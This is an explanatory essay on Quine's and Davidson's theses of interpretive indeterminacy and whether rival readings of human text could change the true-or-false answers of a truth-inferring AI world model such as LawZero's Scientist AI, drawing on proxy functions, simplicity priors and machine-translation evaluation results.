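# Whether the indeterminacy of interpretation is a practical obstacle for AI world models

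## What is interpretive indeterminacy, and why would an AI world model face it?

In the philosophy of language, interpretive indeterminacy is the thesis that even complete evidence of what a speaker says and does fits several conflicting accounts of what the speaker's words mean. The thesis comes mainly from the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Quine added that no further fact makes one of those accounts the correct one.

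Philosophers have studied interpretive indeterminacy for decades. It now bears on AI because some researchers want to build truth-inferring systems, which estimate the probability that a statement is true, using human statements as evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out one such design, called Scientist AI. Such a system makes predictions from a world model, a learned representation of how the world is and works. Much of the material for that model is text that people wrote. To learn about the world from a sentence, the system has to work out both what the writer meant and whether the writer was right, and these two questions are hard to separate.

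### The field linguist

The argument goes back to Quine's 1960 book *Word and Object*. After twenty-five years of objections, Quine (1987) restated it in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, which is shorter and easier to follow.

A linguist arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. The only evidence is what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit", waits for another rabbit, says "Gavagai?" and watches whether people agree. The linguist also has to guess which word means "yes", and can test that guess by repeating people's remarks back to them. People usually agree with what they have just said, so the word they tend to reply with is probably "yes".

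This works for sentences like "It's raining", which people accept or reject according to the scene in front of them. It also gives the linguist a fair idea of words like "not", which turn accepted sentences into rejected ones. But most of what people say has little to do with what is visible at the time. To translate the rest, the linguist has to divide the recorded sentences into words, notice that some of them also appear in the sentences about rabbits and rain, pair them with English words, and extend the pairings to everything else. Quine called the pairings analytical hypotheses and acknowledged that they are guesswork. The result is a translation manual, a dictionary and grammar that together cover even sentences nobody has uttered yet.

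A good translation manual lets conversation run smoothly, avoids crediting the local people with absurd beliefs, and gives them a grammar simple enough for their children to have learned. These demands limit the linguist's guesswork, but they can conflict, and Quine saw no hope of a rule for weighing them. Two competent linguists working separately could disagree about how much oddity to accept in people's beliefs to avoid oddity in their grammar. They could end up with manuals that predict exactly the same behavior, even though each contains translations that the other linguist would reject.

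The rabbit example shows how one guess can compensate for another. Suppose a second linguist thinks "gavagai" applies to brief stages in the life of a rabbit. The first tests this by pointing at one animal twice and asking, in the local language, whether this is the same gavagai as before. People say yes. The first linguist takes this as evidence against stages, because he translates one expression in the question as "is the same as". The second can translate that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", and so would also expect people to say yes.

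Quine's rabbit example supports less of his argument than its fame suggests. As a complete sentence, "Gavagai" is about as secure as translation gets, and replacing rabbits with rabbit stages hardly affects which sentences count as true, as Williams (2008) puts Quine's point in *Gavagai again*. Quine's main claim was about whole sentences, and he admitted that he could not give an example of it, since nobody is going to translate an unknown language from scratch twice. The missing example is a real gap. The claim rests on reflection about how little the data constrain a translator's guesses, and nobody has ever compared two translation manuals produced this way.

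Quine thought the thesis also applied between speakers of the same language, so on his view an AI trained on English would face indeterminacy even though its builders speak English. *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a course handout, reproduces the passage in which he argues this. If we translate English sentences into the foreign language with one manual and back with the other, we get a perverse translation of English into English that fits the behavior of English speakers just as well as the normal one does.

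### Trading beliefs against meanings

Davidson, whose mentor was Quine, has the interpreter say what the world must be like for a foreign sentence to be true, rather than match it with an English sentence as Quine's linguist does. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter concludes that a speaker's "Gavagai!" is true exactly when a rabbit is visible to the speaker at that moment. A reading is one complete assignment of such truth conditions to a speaker's sentences, and two different assignments for the same speaker are rival readings.

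The interpreter can often see which sentences a speaker accepts as true, but that acceptance depends on both what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the resulting circle, in which the interpreter needs to know the beliefs to find the meanings and vice versa. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the speaker is logical and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position, and then work out the meanings from there. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

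People interpret each other's words all the time without noticing. In Davidson's example, which involves two similar kinds of sailing boat, a ketch goes by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may use "yawl" in the normal way and have mistaken the boat, or may see the boat correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Both explanations fit the remark, but the second is more likely if the friend has good eyes and a clear view.

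An interpreter's single trade of this sort is easy to expose by asking the friend to describe a yawl, but systematic trades are harder to expose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence tests the whole theory of a speaker's language, never the interpretation of one sentence alone, so an interpreter can reinterpret one sentence and make up for it with changes elsewhere in the theory.

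Charity lets the interpreter get started, but it is a policy of presuming that people are mostly right, adopted before the interpreter knows anything about this speaker. It allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, such as a misjudgment in bad light. It is still an awkward policy for a machine whose purpose includes finding out where people are wrong.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

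*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates Quine's thesis into two claims. The first is that several conflicting translations fit all the observable data. The second, more striking claim is that there is no fact of the matter about which of them is right.

Underdetermination is the claim that the evidence, available or possible, does not single out one reading, whether or not some further fact does. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that several readings fit all possible evidence and no further fact makes one of them correct.

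Two theories of nature might agree with every observation anyone could ever make. Quine, a realist about nature, thought there would still be a fact about how nature is. He thought translation was different. If two linguists disagree over a sentence and nothing the speakers could do would bear on the disagreement, then there is no fact about which linguist is right. He also argued that translation stays open even after scientists have settled on one of the possible theories of nature. This should concern anyone building a world model, because on Quine's view a machine with a complete theory of physics would still have to choose how to interpret what people say.

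Davidson accepted that several theories of a speaker can fit the evidence equally well, but was much less troubled by it. He compared the choice to the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If all rival readings are like that, a truth-inferring system can pick any of them and convert between them. But in 1960 Quine allowed for a worse case, in which two rival manuals might translate the same foreign sentence into different English sentences, one true and the other false.

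For someone building a system, the second part of the thesis matters less than the first. A machine that cannot tell two readings apart has the same problem whether or not a hidden fact favors one of them. The existence of such a fact affects only whether it is worth continuing to look for it.

### How Scientist AI meets the problem

Scientist AI comes from LawZero, the AI safety organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Its core component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model instead computes the probabilities of which words come next. Rival manuals make the same predictions about what people say, so a system that only predicts talk never has to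 choose between them, but a system that reports on truth does, at least where the manuals differ about what is true.

The design first sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements go into factual syntax, the form for claims about the world itself. The rest, which is most ordinary text, goes in as communication acts. A communication act records that a named source said something at a particular place and time, without asserting that the statement is true. Factual syntax can also express hypotheses and queries whose truth nobody has observed.

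Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record that the FAQ made this claim is true. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate question, and the design gives it a separate truth variable, an unobserved quantity v that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the claim's truth variable has to be among the candidate explanations for why someone said it. The system begins with prior probabilities P₀ and a dataset Dₙ of n records, and the number it tries to approximate is the posterior, the probability left after updating on the data:

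Pₙ(v = 1) = P₀(v = 1 | Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues expect the Flat Earth claim to end up with a negligible posterior because it conflicts with most of the data. They are very likely right, but the variable's name is a string of words, which does not by itself determine which state of affairs the variable stands for. An accelerometer lying on the ground registers about 9.8 m/s² upward, and general relativity treats anything resting on the ground as accelerating upward at that rate. A very charitable interpreter could therefore read the FAQ's sentence as close to true, while a literal-minded one would find a false belief about a moving Earth. This is Davidson's trade again, and here it changes whether the claim counts as true. The society's other claims, starting with the flatness of the Earth, make the charitable reading hard to sustain, so this case is easy. The Predictor still has to get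 it right and apply the same reading that the person asking has in mind.

Bengio and colleagues warn that competence with language does not guarantee that a statement in factual syntax means what its designers intended, and they list an adequate grasp of meaning among the assumptions that builders would have to test. Their main reason for confidence is that a deviant meaning should make the data harder to compress. They also do not plan to start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, so it would have to learn what English sentences mean from the sorted records. Its task would be somewhat like that of Quine's linguist, though it would have far more evidence.

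Measurements and proofs can serve as anchors, independently verified facts that help test an interpretation. They do not fully remove the problem, because factual records also consist of words, and somebody has to decide what qualifies as a fact. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is not a direct measurement. LawZero lists the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as a factual statement, but then says that everything beyond measurements, code outputs and proven mathematics goes in as a communication act. A finished procedure might resolve this, but so far the sorting step exists only as a set of requirements.

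### When indeterminacy would matter in practice

Quine thought people who use translations need not worry about his thesis. A good translation manual fits what people say at every point where others can check it against a shared situation, and Quine wrote that "what does not surface at any checkpoint can do no harm". That seems reasonable for trade and conversation, but it is less reassuring when people consult a machine because they cannot check the answer themselves, and then act on that answer.

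Indeterminacy is therefore a practical obstacle, and not just one in principle, if rival readings that survive the evidence give different answers to questions people need answered. The relativistic reading of the Flat Earth FAQ does not meet this test because the rest of the evidence counts so heavily against it. The rabbit-stage reading may well survive all the evidence, but it gives the same answers to anyone who needs to know something about rabbits. The test also applies to underdetermination, since a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not some undiscovered fact would have corrected it.

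Nick Bostrom argued in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that there is an interesting sense in which indeterminacy comes in degrees, and he thought the degree was probably not very high. Even a low degree could be a serious problem for a truth-inferring system, though, if the remaining disagreements are concentrated in the questions people most want it to answer.

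## Which kinds of indeterminacy can change a true-or-false answer?

A truth-inferring system evaluates only whole statements, so if two readings agree about the truth of every sentence, it gives the same answers whichever one it has learned. Some of the best-known arguments for indeterminacy concern readings like these. Builders have more reason for concern about other arguments, which involve readings that make the same sentence true under one and false under another.

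### Swapping what words refer to

Rival readings can differ over what a word refers to, such as rabbits or rabbit stages. Philosophers also have a mechanical method for producing such readings for any language. It assigns every name to a different object, then compensates by reinterpreting the predicates, which are the words and phrases that are true of some things and not others.

Suppose a tiny language has three names, "Mercury", "Venus" and "Mars", and two predicates, "has moons" and "is closer to the Sun than the Earth is". Ordinarily, "has moons" is true of Mars alone, and the other predicate is true of Mercury and Venus. We can shift the names so that "Mercury" refers to Venus, "Venus" refers to Mars and "Mars" refers to Mercury. If we shift the predicates in the same way, "has moons" becomes true of Mercury alone, and the other predicate becomes true of Venus and Mars.

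| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading | True on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury has moons | Is Mercury in {Mars}? | Is Venus in {Mercury}? | No |
| Venus has moons | Is Venus in {Mars}? | Is Mars in {Mercury}? | No |
| Mars has moons | Is Mars in {Mars}? | Is Mercury in {Mercury}? | Yes |
| Mercury is closer to the Sun | Is Mercury in {Mercury, Venus}? | Is Venus in {Venus, Mars}? | Yes |
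| Venus is closer to the Sun | Is Venus in {Mercury, Venus}? | Is Mars in {Venus, Mars}? | Yes |
| Mars is closer to the Sun | Is Mars in {Mercury, Venus}? | Is Mercury in {Venus, Mars}? | No |

The general argument is short. Let f be the shift, which sends each object to exactly one object and never sends two objects to the same place. Suppose a name refers to n and a predicate is true of the things in the set E. After the shift, the name refers to f(n) and the predicate is true of the things in f(E), the set of objects that f assigns to the members of E. Then

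f(n) is in f(E) exactly when n is in E

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs too, because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something has moons" also survives, since f(E) has exactly as many members as E.

The shift has to cover names and predicates together. If we shifted only the names, "Mars has moons" would be about Mercury and would be false. If both shift, the new objects can be as strange as we like. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, describes a reading on which "Aristotle" refers to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Davidson's own example, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.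 Quine called this kind of mapping a proxy function, and one of his examples mapped each physical object to the rest of the physical universe.

*Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) points out that people accept "It's raining" on some occasions and reject it on others. A reading therefore has to give the sentence the right truth value in every possible situation, not just today's. Applying the shift separately in each situation achieves this, and it preserves the truth conditions of every sentence. A system like Scientist AI needs this stronger result because its users will ask about situations that have not happened yet.

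If "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend Beth, then "Asa runs" is false in a situation where Asa runs but Beth was never born. Williams doubts that this addresses the underlying problem, because someone could instead map people to numbers, which arguably exist in every situation.

Nimtz thinks the way people use words rules out most of these shifts. People shout "A tiger!" when a tiger is in front of them, so whatever "tiger" refers to should come and go with the tiger. Sequences of numbers and the rest of the universe do not. This part of his argument still allows "tiger" to refer to a tiger's surface or its center of gravity. The dispute is important for the theory of reference, but it makes almost no difference to a system that only reports how probable sentences are, because neither the shifts Nimtz would exclude nor the ones he would allow change any sentence's truth value.

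### The comparison with temperature scales

Besides Fahrenheit and Celsius, Davidson used an example about how much a person values three options, which Pietroski quotes in *A Defense of Derangement* (1994). If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture the person's values, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. The formula 15x − 32 converts the first set into the second and preserves the order and the equal gaps. Nothing about the person corresponds to the difference between the two sets. Pietroski adds that there can still be a fact about how hot something is even though no temperature scale is uniquely correct.

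The comparison with measurement works well for shifted reference but is less reassuring when interpretations disagree about which sentences are true. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth and concludes that both have equivalents in measurement theory. Even if that is right, indeterminacy of truth can cause problems that indeterminacy of reference cannot.

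Suppose a forecast says "30 degrees" without giving the scale. That is hot in Celsius but just below freezing in Fahrenheit. The weather is definite and the conversion is easy, but anyone who guesses the wrong scale will dress for the wrong weather. Shifted reference never creates this problem, because the choice of shift doesn't affect whether any sentence is true. When the choice of reading does change whether a sentence is true, the person asking has to know which reading the answer assumes.

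The comparison also depends on a conversion rule. A temperature in Fahrenheit is always 1.8 times the Celsius figure, plus 32. Nobody has shown that there would always be a similar rule for converting between rival readings of a whole language.

### Rival translations of whole sentences

Quine's claim that two good manuals could translate whole sentences in conflicting ways is a greater threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main argument for it, in which two translators believe the same theory of the world, A. They know of another theory, B, which predicts all the same observations but strikes both of them as bizarre. The local people's reactions to what they see fit either theory, so one translator can credit them with A and the other with B. If A and B contradict each other, one translator will count a sentence as true that the other counts as false.

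The argument has weak points. Quine later came close to giving up the claim that two theories with the same observable consequences could contradict each other. A translation also has to preserve more than reactions to what is visible. Peter Hylton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, notes that accepting one sentence makes a speaker more or less likely to accept others, and that a good translation should presumably preserve those connections. It is an open question whether two translation manuals could preserve all this and still disagree, and Quine called the thesis a conjecture in some of his late work.

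Hylton expects no examples, "perhaps except of an exceedingly artificial kind", because a rival manual would have to differ across the whole language. Bostrom examined several proposed examples in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* and rejected them all.

- The philosopher Gerald Massey devised manuals that reverse what speakers are doing. On one of them, a person who seems to be telling the truth is lying. Bostrom replied that this works only if no facts about behavior or psychology bear on whether people are agreeing, disagreeing or lying.
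- In one set of axioms for geometry, swapping the words "point" and "plane" leaves every axiom true. That is only because the axioms give the words no further meaning. It does not follow that someone looking at a dot could be reporting a plane.
- Henri Poincaré described a finite universe in which everything shrinks as it approaches the edge. Its inhabitants would observe exactly what they would observe in an infinite universe where nothing shrinks, but only the finite universe has a center. To get rival translations out of this, a translator would also have to fit the theories' words to all their everyday uses, and it is not obvious that anyone could.

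The lack of examples is weaker evidence against Quine than it looks, because rival translation manuals could exist without anyone noticing. Bostrom suggested how this could happen. A small child's language is so closely tied to what is visible that no rival manual would fit it. As the vocabulary grows, a second, very different translation may at some point also work. By then translators already have one that works, and they keep extending it.

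Attempts to prove Quine wrong have not settled the matter either. Robert Kirk imagined two children with identical dispositions learning, in small steps, English and a language made of English words spelled backwards. He argued that rival translations could not arise at any step. Bostrom objected that children learn many theoretical words from explanations rather than strict definitions, so the two could understand a new word differently and still talk successfully with each other.

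Nobody can currently name a question that an AI system would get wrong because interpretation is indeterminate. Machine learning might change that. Unlike a field linguist, a developer can train a system many times from different random starting points and compare the results. Agreement among the results would not prove much, since similar networks probably favor similar solutions. But if two of the trained systems fitted all the data equally well and consistently gave different answers about whether some statement was true, they would come close to an example of indeterminacy changing a true-or-false answer, which Quine never had.

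### Trades between belief and meaning

Disagreements about truth are much easier to find when interpreting a single speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of someone who often calls green things, such as emeralds, "blue". An interpreter can take the speaker to mean green by "blue", which makes "That emerald is blue" true as the speaker uses it, or to mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds, which makes the sentence false. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which interpretation is right, so the interpreter can choose either but must stick to it.

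This trade has little effect on the answers to questions about emeralds. If the speaker reliably says "blue" when looking at something green, then a report of a blue stone is evidence of a green one, whichever interpretation is correct. The two interpretations disagree only about what the speaker meant and whether the speaker was right.

Answers about the world can change when two explanations of a speaker's past remarks support different conclusions from the next one. Suppose a friend calls a ketch a yawl, then phones the next day from another harbor to say a yawl has just come in. The new boat is probably a yawl if the friend misjudged yesterday's boat, but probably a ketch if the friend uses "yawl" for ketches. A photograph would settle the question, but a system with only the phone call has to choose an explanation or divide its probability between the two.

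On one approach Williams describes, a sentence counts as true only if it is true on every acceptable reading, and if those readings conflict, it is neither true nor false. Scientist AI cannot represent that third outcome because each of its truth variables is either 1 or 0, so a conflict between readings would have to show up in the probability. A user who saw 0.5 could not tell whether the system was unsure about the boat or about the word.

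### Ordinary unclear language

Many sentences are unclear for reasons unrelated to Quine's or Davidson's arguments. Some contain ambiguous words, such as "gift", which means a present in English but, as Williams mentions, applies to poisons in Scandinavian languages. Others are vague. "This room is warm" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false at 19 degrees Celsius, even among people who agree about what "warm" means. Others, such as "Hello!", can't be true or false at all. Nimtz stresses that the arguments for indeterminacy of reference would apply even to a language with no ambiguity or vagueness.

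These ordinary problems will probably spoil more answers in practice than anything Quine described, but we can fix them by, for example, finding out which language a label is in or giving the temperature of the room. Bengio and colleagues classify "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as invalid statements for their system, and would replace them with statements that can be true or false, such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". But asking for clarification would not expose a fully worked-out rival reading, because that reading would reinterpret the reply as well.

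### Kilograms and pounds

The Scientist AI design also contains alternatives that no measurement can separate. Its world model draws on candidate causal models, each of which specifies what every variable depends on. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system will not be able to tell some of these models apart. In their example, mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds in one model, and the reverse is true in the other.

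One kilogram is always about 2.2 pounds, so both models can give any set of measurements the same probability. This is a likelihood tie, in which the data cannot favor either model and any preference between them has to come from the prior. The tie doesn't affect the answers to questions about how heavy something is.

In a causal model, forcing a variable to take a new value affects only the variables that depend on it. Suppose two models fit the data equally well, but in one an object's mass in pounds causes its mass in kilograms, and in the other the causation runs the opposite way. Directly changing the mass in pounds would change the mass in kilograms in the first model but not in the second. This tie is harmless because nobody could change one figure without changing the other. A tie between two models of a disease would be more serious if a doctor could act on either variable and had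 no record of anyone having done so.

### Questions about beliefs and about the machine

Shifted reference doesn't change the answer as long as the question is about whole sentences. The question of whether a speaker believes that Mars has moons describes the belief with a whole sentence, so the shift cancels out as before. *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement* (Davies, 1999) discusses a theory that treats belief reports in roughly this way. On that theory, saying that someone has a belief is like saying that an object weighs 10 grams, which doesn't imply any causal connection between the object and the number 10.

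If someone asks which planet the belief is about, the shift no longer cancels out, and the answer is Mars on the ordinary reading but Mercury on the shifted one. Nimtz considers this disastrous for Quine's view. People think what they say, so if their words do not refer to anything in particular, their thoughts are not about anything in particular either.

*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) explains why indeterminacy did not alarm Quine. For Quine, to say that another person's word refers to rabbits is to translate it as "rabbit", and it is trivial that our own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. A system that answers in its user's language could likewise choose the plain translation and keep to it. Its answer "Mars" would then be useful even if an odder translation fitted the evidence equally well.

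Belief-meaning trades are a bigger problem for true-or-false answers. Suppose a jeweler sells a green stone and describes it as blue. Anyone can check the stone's color, but we can't learn from it whether the jeweler lied, made a mistake or uses "blue" in an unusual way. Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so their system can only infer them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that most claims about what people believe are factual, because they correspond to physical states of the nervous system. He made an exception for some lofty beliefs, such as belief in the essential nobility of man, which are hard to distinguish from lip service. If he was right, most questions about belief have a right answer, but a system would rarely have anything to check its answer against.

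The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside a neural network and ask what one component refers to. They cannot answer this from the network's outputs, because a scrambled set of labels with compensating changes elsewhere would account for those outputs equally well. Nimtz's argument about tigers is more useful here than it was for whole sentences. If a component becomes active only when a picture contains a tiger, researchers have good reason not to label it "cherry", but they cannot tell from this whether to label it "tiger" or "surface of a tiger".

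Bengio and colleagues want their system to state its reasoning in sentences, which would let people ask about whole statements instead of components. They concede that the network could also contain beliefs it cannot express in sentences. Researchers would have no sentence to check for those beliefs and would have to rely on the label.

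## Why might a large body of evidence make indeterminacy harmless?

An AI system would have far more evidence than Quine's linguist. It can learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, along with measurements, computer outputs and proofs. Given all this evidence, the rival readings that change true-or-false answers might be too improbable to matter. Supporters of this view can point to the language the system shares with its users, to the longer descriptions that strange readings require, and to how well translation already works.

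### Taking English at face value

Suppose someone asks a truth-inferring system, in English, whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. The system has no foreign sentence to translate, so it can take the words at face value, treating "water" as a word for water, and then work out whether water behaves that way.

Quine allowed this for one's own language, and it fits his account of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought calling a sentence true is in effect asserting it, so to say that "Tin melts at 232 °C" is true is just to say that tin melts at 232 °C. He also thought we judge truth from within our own best theory of the world, because there is no independent standpoint. On this view, a system that reports on tin in English doesn't need a separate theory of how English words connect to tin.

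Scientist AI names its variables by a similar policy. Bengio and colleagues use the same string of words for the content of a recorded claim and for the variable for whether that claim is true. A user who asks about the claim can type that string again, and the simplest assumption is that it means the same thing each time.

Taking sentences at face value, as plain English, also keeps a system from switching between interpretations, whether or not plain English is the only correct choice. In the passage reproduced in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation*, Quine notes that two translation manuals can both work and still produce incoherent results if a translator alternates between them from sentence to sentence. A system that switched interpretations this way could contradict itself without being wrong about the world.

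But taking words at face value only works for someone who already speaks the language. Knowing that "boils" means boiling helps only if you already use "boiling" the way other people do. A system that had learned Quine's perverse translation of English into English would also take its words at face value, and its answers would look just like ours. English speakers also differ among themselves. In a British newspaper from 1950, "a billion pounds" probably means a million million pounds, so the modern meaning of "billion" in the user's question may be the wrong one for the evidence.

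A builder who relies on face value therefore knows that the answers should use the user's reading, but cannot be sure that the system has learned it.

### Why a strange reading is expensive

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect that a large body of evidence will make indeterminacy harmless. A single truth variable has to fit many kinds of record, including paraphrases and translations of the claim, other claims that follow from it or contradict it, and measurements. A mistaken reading may fit some of these, but to fit them all it will usually need a list of exceptions, which makes it longer to describe.

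Many kinds of evidence bear on how altitude affects the boiling point of water. A hiker complains that pasta took too long to cook in a mountain hut. A French cookbook recommends longer cooking times at altitude. A physics textbook derives the lower boiling point from air pressure, while someone on a forum insists that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. A thermometer in a pot of boiling water in La Paz, about 3,600 meters above sea level, shows roughly 88 °C.

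Suppose the system interprets "lower" as "higher", but only in sentences about mountains. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" would then be false, and the system would have to explain why so many people who cook at altitude share the same false belief. It could instead reinterpret the thermometer reading, but then it would need further exceptions for numbers, cooking times and the French word for "lower".

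Scientist AI's prior is supposed to favor short descriptions exponentially. In the simplest version, every extra bit, or yes-or-no choice, in the description of a reading halves its prior probability. If a strange reading takes 40 more bits to describe than the plain one, then after the system has seen the dataset Dₙ,

Pₙ(strange) / Pₙ(plain) = 2⁻⁴⁰ × P₀(Dₙ | strange) / P₀(Dₙ | plain)

Forty extra bits make the strange reading start out about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times less probable. Forty bits are only enough for five characters of ordinary computer text, and an exception for sentences about mountains would probably take more.

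The last fraction in the formula lets evidence offset the penalty on a strange reading. If mountain people really did say "lower" when they meant higher, the strange reading would predict their remarks better than the plain one. Suppose it gave each remark a probability close to 1, and the plain reading gave each a probability of 0.5. About forty remarks would then cancel the whole penalty. Forty remarks are a tiny part of a large dataset, so this kind of prior wouldn't stop a system from discovering unusual ways of speaking. The prior determines which reading is favored only when both predict the remarks equally well, so that the fraction equals 1.

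The trillion-to-one figure applies to a single rival, but there are about a trillion different strings of 40 bits. If every string described a workable reading, the rivals together would be about as probable as the plain reading. Most of the strings presumably describe nothing usable, and the workable readings would tend to differ from the plain one on different sentences. Their combined effect on any one answer is therefore probably small, but this is a guess, because nobody has listed the readings.

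### Modeling facts as well as talk

Bengio and colleagues also use compression to argue that the system will model the world itself, not only what people say about it. They assume that, with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior will typically give factual variables a central role. They reason that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, which in turn cause their statements, so a model that includes the facts should predict the statements better than one that gives the statements no cause.

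Suppose 1,000 people independently test whether a powder dissolves in water, and each has a 95% chance of reporting the right answer. A model that treats every report as a separate coin toss needs 1,000 bits to record them all. A model with one variable for whether the powder dissolves needs 1 bit for that variable and about 0.29 bits for each report, or roughly 287 bits in total. The second model also has to describe how testing leads to mostly correct reports, but it still uses fewer bits overall if that description takes less than about 700.

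Facts also constrain one another in a way that reports do not. If one person says the powder dissolved and another says it did not, the records of what they said can both be true, but the powder cannot both dissolve and fail to dissolve under the same conditions.

The argument's weak point is that a single variable for what chemists generally believe about the powder could save almost as many bits as the factual variable. It would save even more if the chemists had all copied the same mistake. The factual variable saves more when it explains something that belief can't, such as the weight of the residue left in the beaker. The argument is therefore much more persuasive for claims that help explain some measurement than for claims that people only talk about.

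Bengio and colleagues treat the dominance of factual variables as a premise that builders would have to validate. They suggest checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether the system handles contradiction and entailment correctly. They also suggest comparing pairs of queries that differ only in whether they are about a claim or about someone having made it. This last test might reveal that a system had learned what chemists believe instead of what powders do.

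### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

The compression argument relies on a preference for short descriptions, which does not come from the data. A builder who started with a different prior could choose a different reading from among those that fit the data equally well.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. If that language had one short word for "lower, except in sentences about mountains, where it means higher", the strange reading would be short to describe and the ordinary one would need the exceptions. This effect has a limit, because switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. But that program could easily take thousands of bits, far more than a 40-bit gap.

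A prior over description lengths also gives a rule for weighing simple grammar against believable beliefs, which Quine thought nobody could provide. If one reading needs 10 more bits than another to describe the grammar, but 25 fewer to describe the speakers' beliefs because those beliefs are less peculiar, the prior favors it by 15 bits. Quine could reply that the designers chose this weighting rather than discovered it.

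That answer seems right, but it is a bigger problem for a theory of meaning than for an engineer, who only needs to give simplicity a weight that leads to the reading users have in mind. A preference for simplicity may help, because every language has to be simple enough for children to learn. But nobody has shown that the descriptions a computer can store most briefly are also the ones that come most easily to children.

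### The comparison with general scepticism

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, argues that strange readings don't deserve this much attention. He imagines a speaker whose word "rabbit" keeps switching between meaning a rabbit and meaning an undetached part of one, perhaps because a mad scientist is tampering with the speaker's brain. The speaker's behavior wouldn't change, but we would still dismiss the idea, because we assume that things stay the same unless we have evidence that they have changed. McGinn thinks we can likewise assume that other people mean the same things by their words as we do, since they have similar senses, needs and lives.

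Physics has hypotheses like this too. McGinn's examples are that electrons and protons keep exchanging charges with no observable effect, and that Einstein's theory is true of space only when someone is testing it. The evidence may not logically exclude these possibilities, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about an electron's charge. McGinn thinks we likewise have no reason to conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

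The comparison applies well to an AI system, because a system that gave serious weight to every such possibility could not predict anything. Scientist AI's design already requires each variable about the future to share its causal mechanism with some variable about the past, which in effect assumes that the laws of nature won't change. Assuming that "boils" will mean the same thing tomorrow as it did yesterday adds only a little to this.

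McGinn's argument is less successful as a refutation of Quine. McGinn says that translation ought to be impossible if Quine is right, but Quine never doubted that people translate successfully, only that there is a single correct way to do it. Quine also rejected general scepticism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he saw no sense in which the world could differ from a theory that agreed with every possible observation. If the alternative interpretations are bizarre, a builder has good reason to assign them very little probability, but they may still fit the evidence.

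Uniformity is also a safer assumption about electrons than about words. As far as anyone knows, electrons all have the same charge, but people use words differently, and meanings drift over the years. McGinn's rule allows for this because it applies only when there is no sign of anything unusual. The rule excludes the interpretation on which "rabbit" refers to rabbit parts, but it doesn't settle whether a friend who calls a ketch a yawl has misidentified the boat or uses the word differently, since neither would be unusual.

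### Evidence from translation that works

People have traded, negotiated and done science across languages for thousands of years, and there are now figures on how well software translates. At WMT, an annual machine translation competition, experts mark the errors in translations by competing systems and in a human reference translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compares the rankings from several years. The human reference came first in five of the six language pairs with available data in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year it placed second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese, for example, and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. The organizers now worry that their tests are too easy, and their report on the next competition is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

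Doing better than the reference is easier than it sounds, because the experts found errors in between 19% and 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Judges also disagree about quality. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes the evaluation of translations as highly subjective, and finds that on some tasks language models agree with human judges about as well as the judges agree with each other. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, but if they differ only in style, the differences are not evidence of Quine's rival manuals.

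A truth-inferring system needs translations that preserve truth, and automatic quality scores measure this poorly. Kim and colleagues altered names in reference translations, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso, and then scored the same machine translations against the correct and altered versions. A reliable score should drop when the reference is wrong. Scores from chrF, a widely used metric that counts matching strings of characters, rose in 98% of cases. Scores from the two most robust metrics still rose in 23% and 27% of cases. All five reference-based metrics did much better when the researchers reversed a negation, failing in only 2% to 7% of cases.

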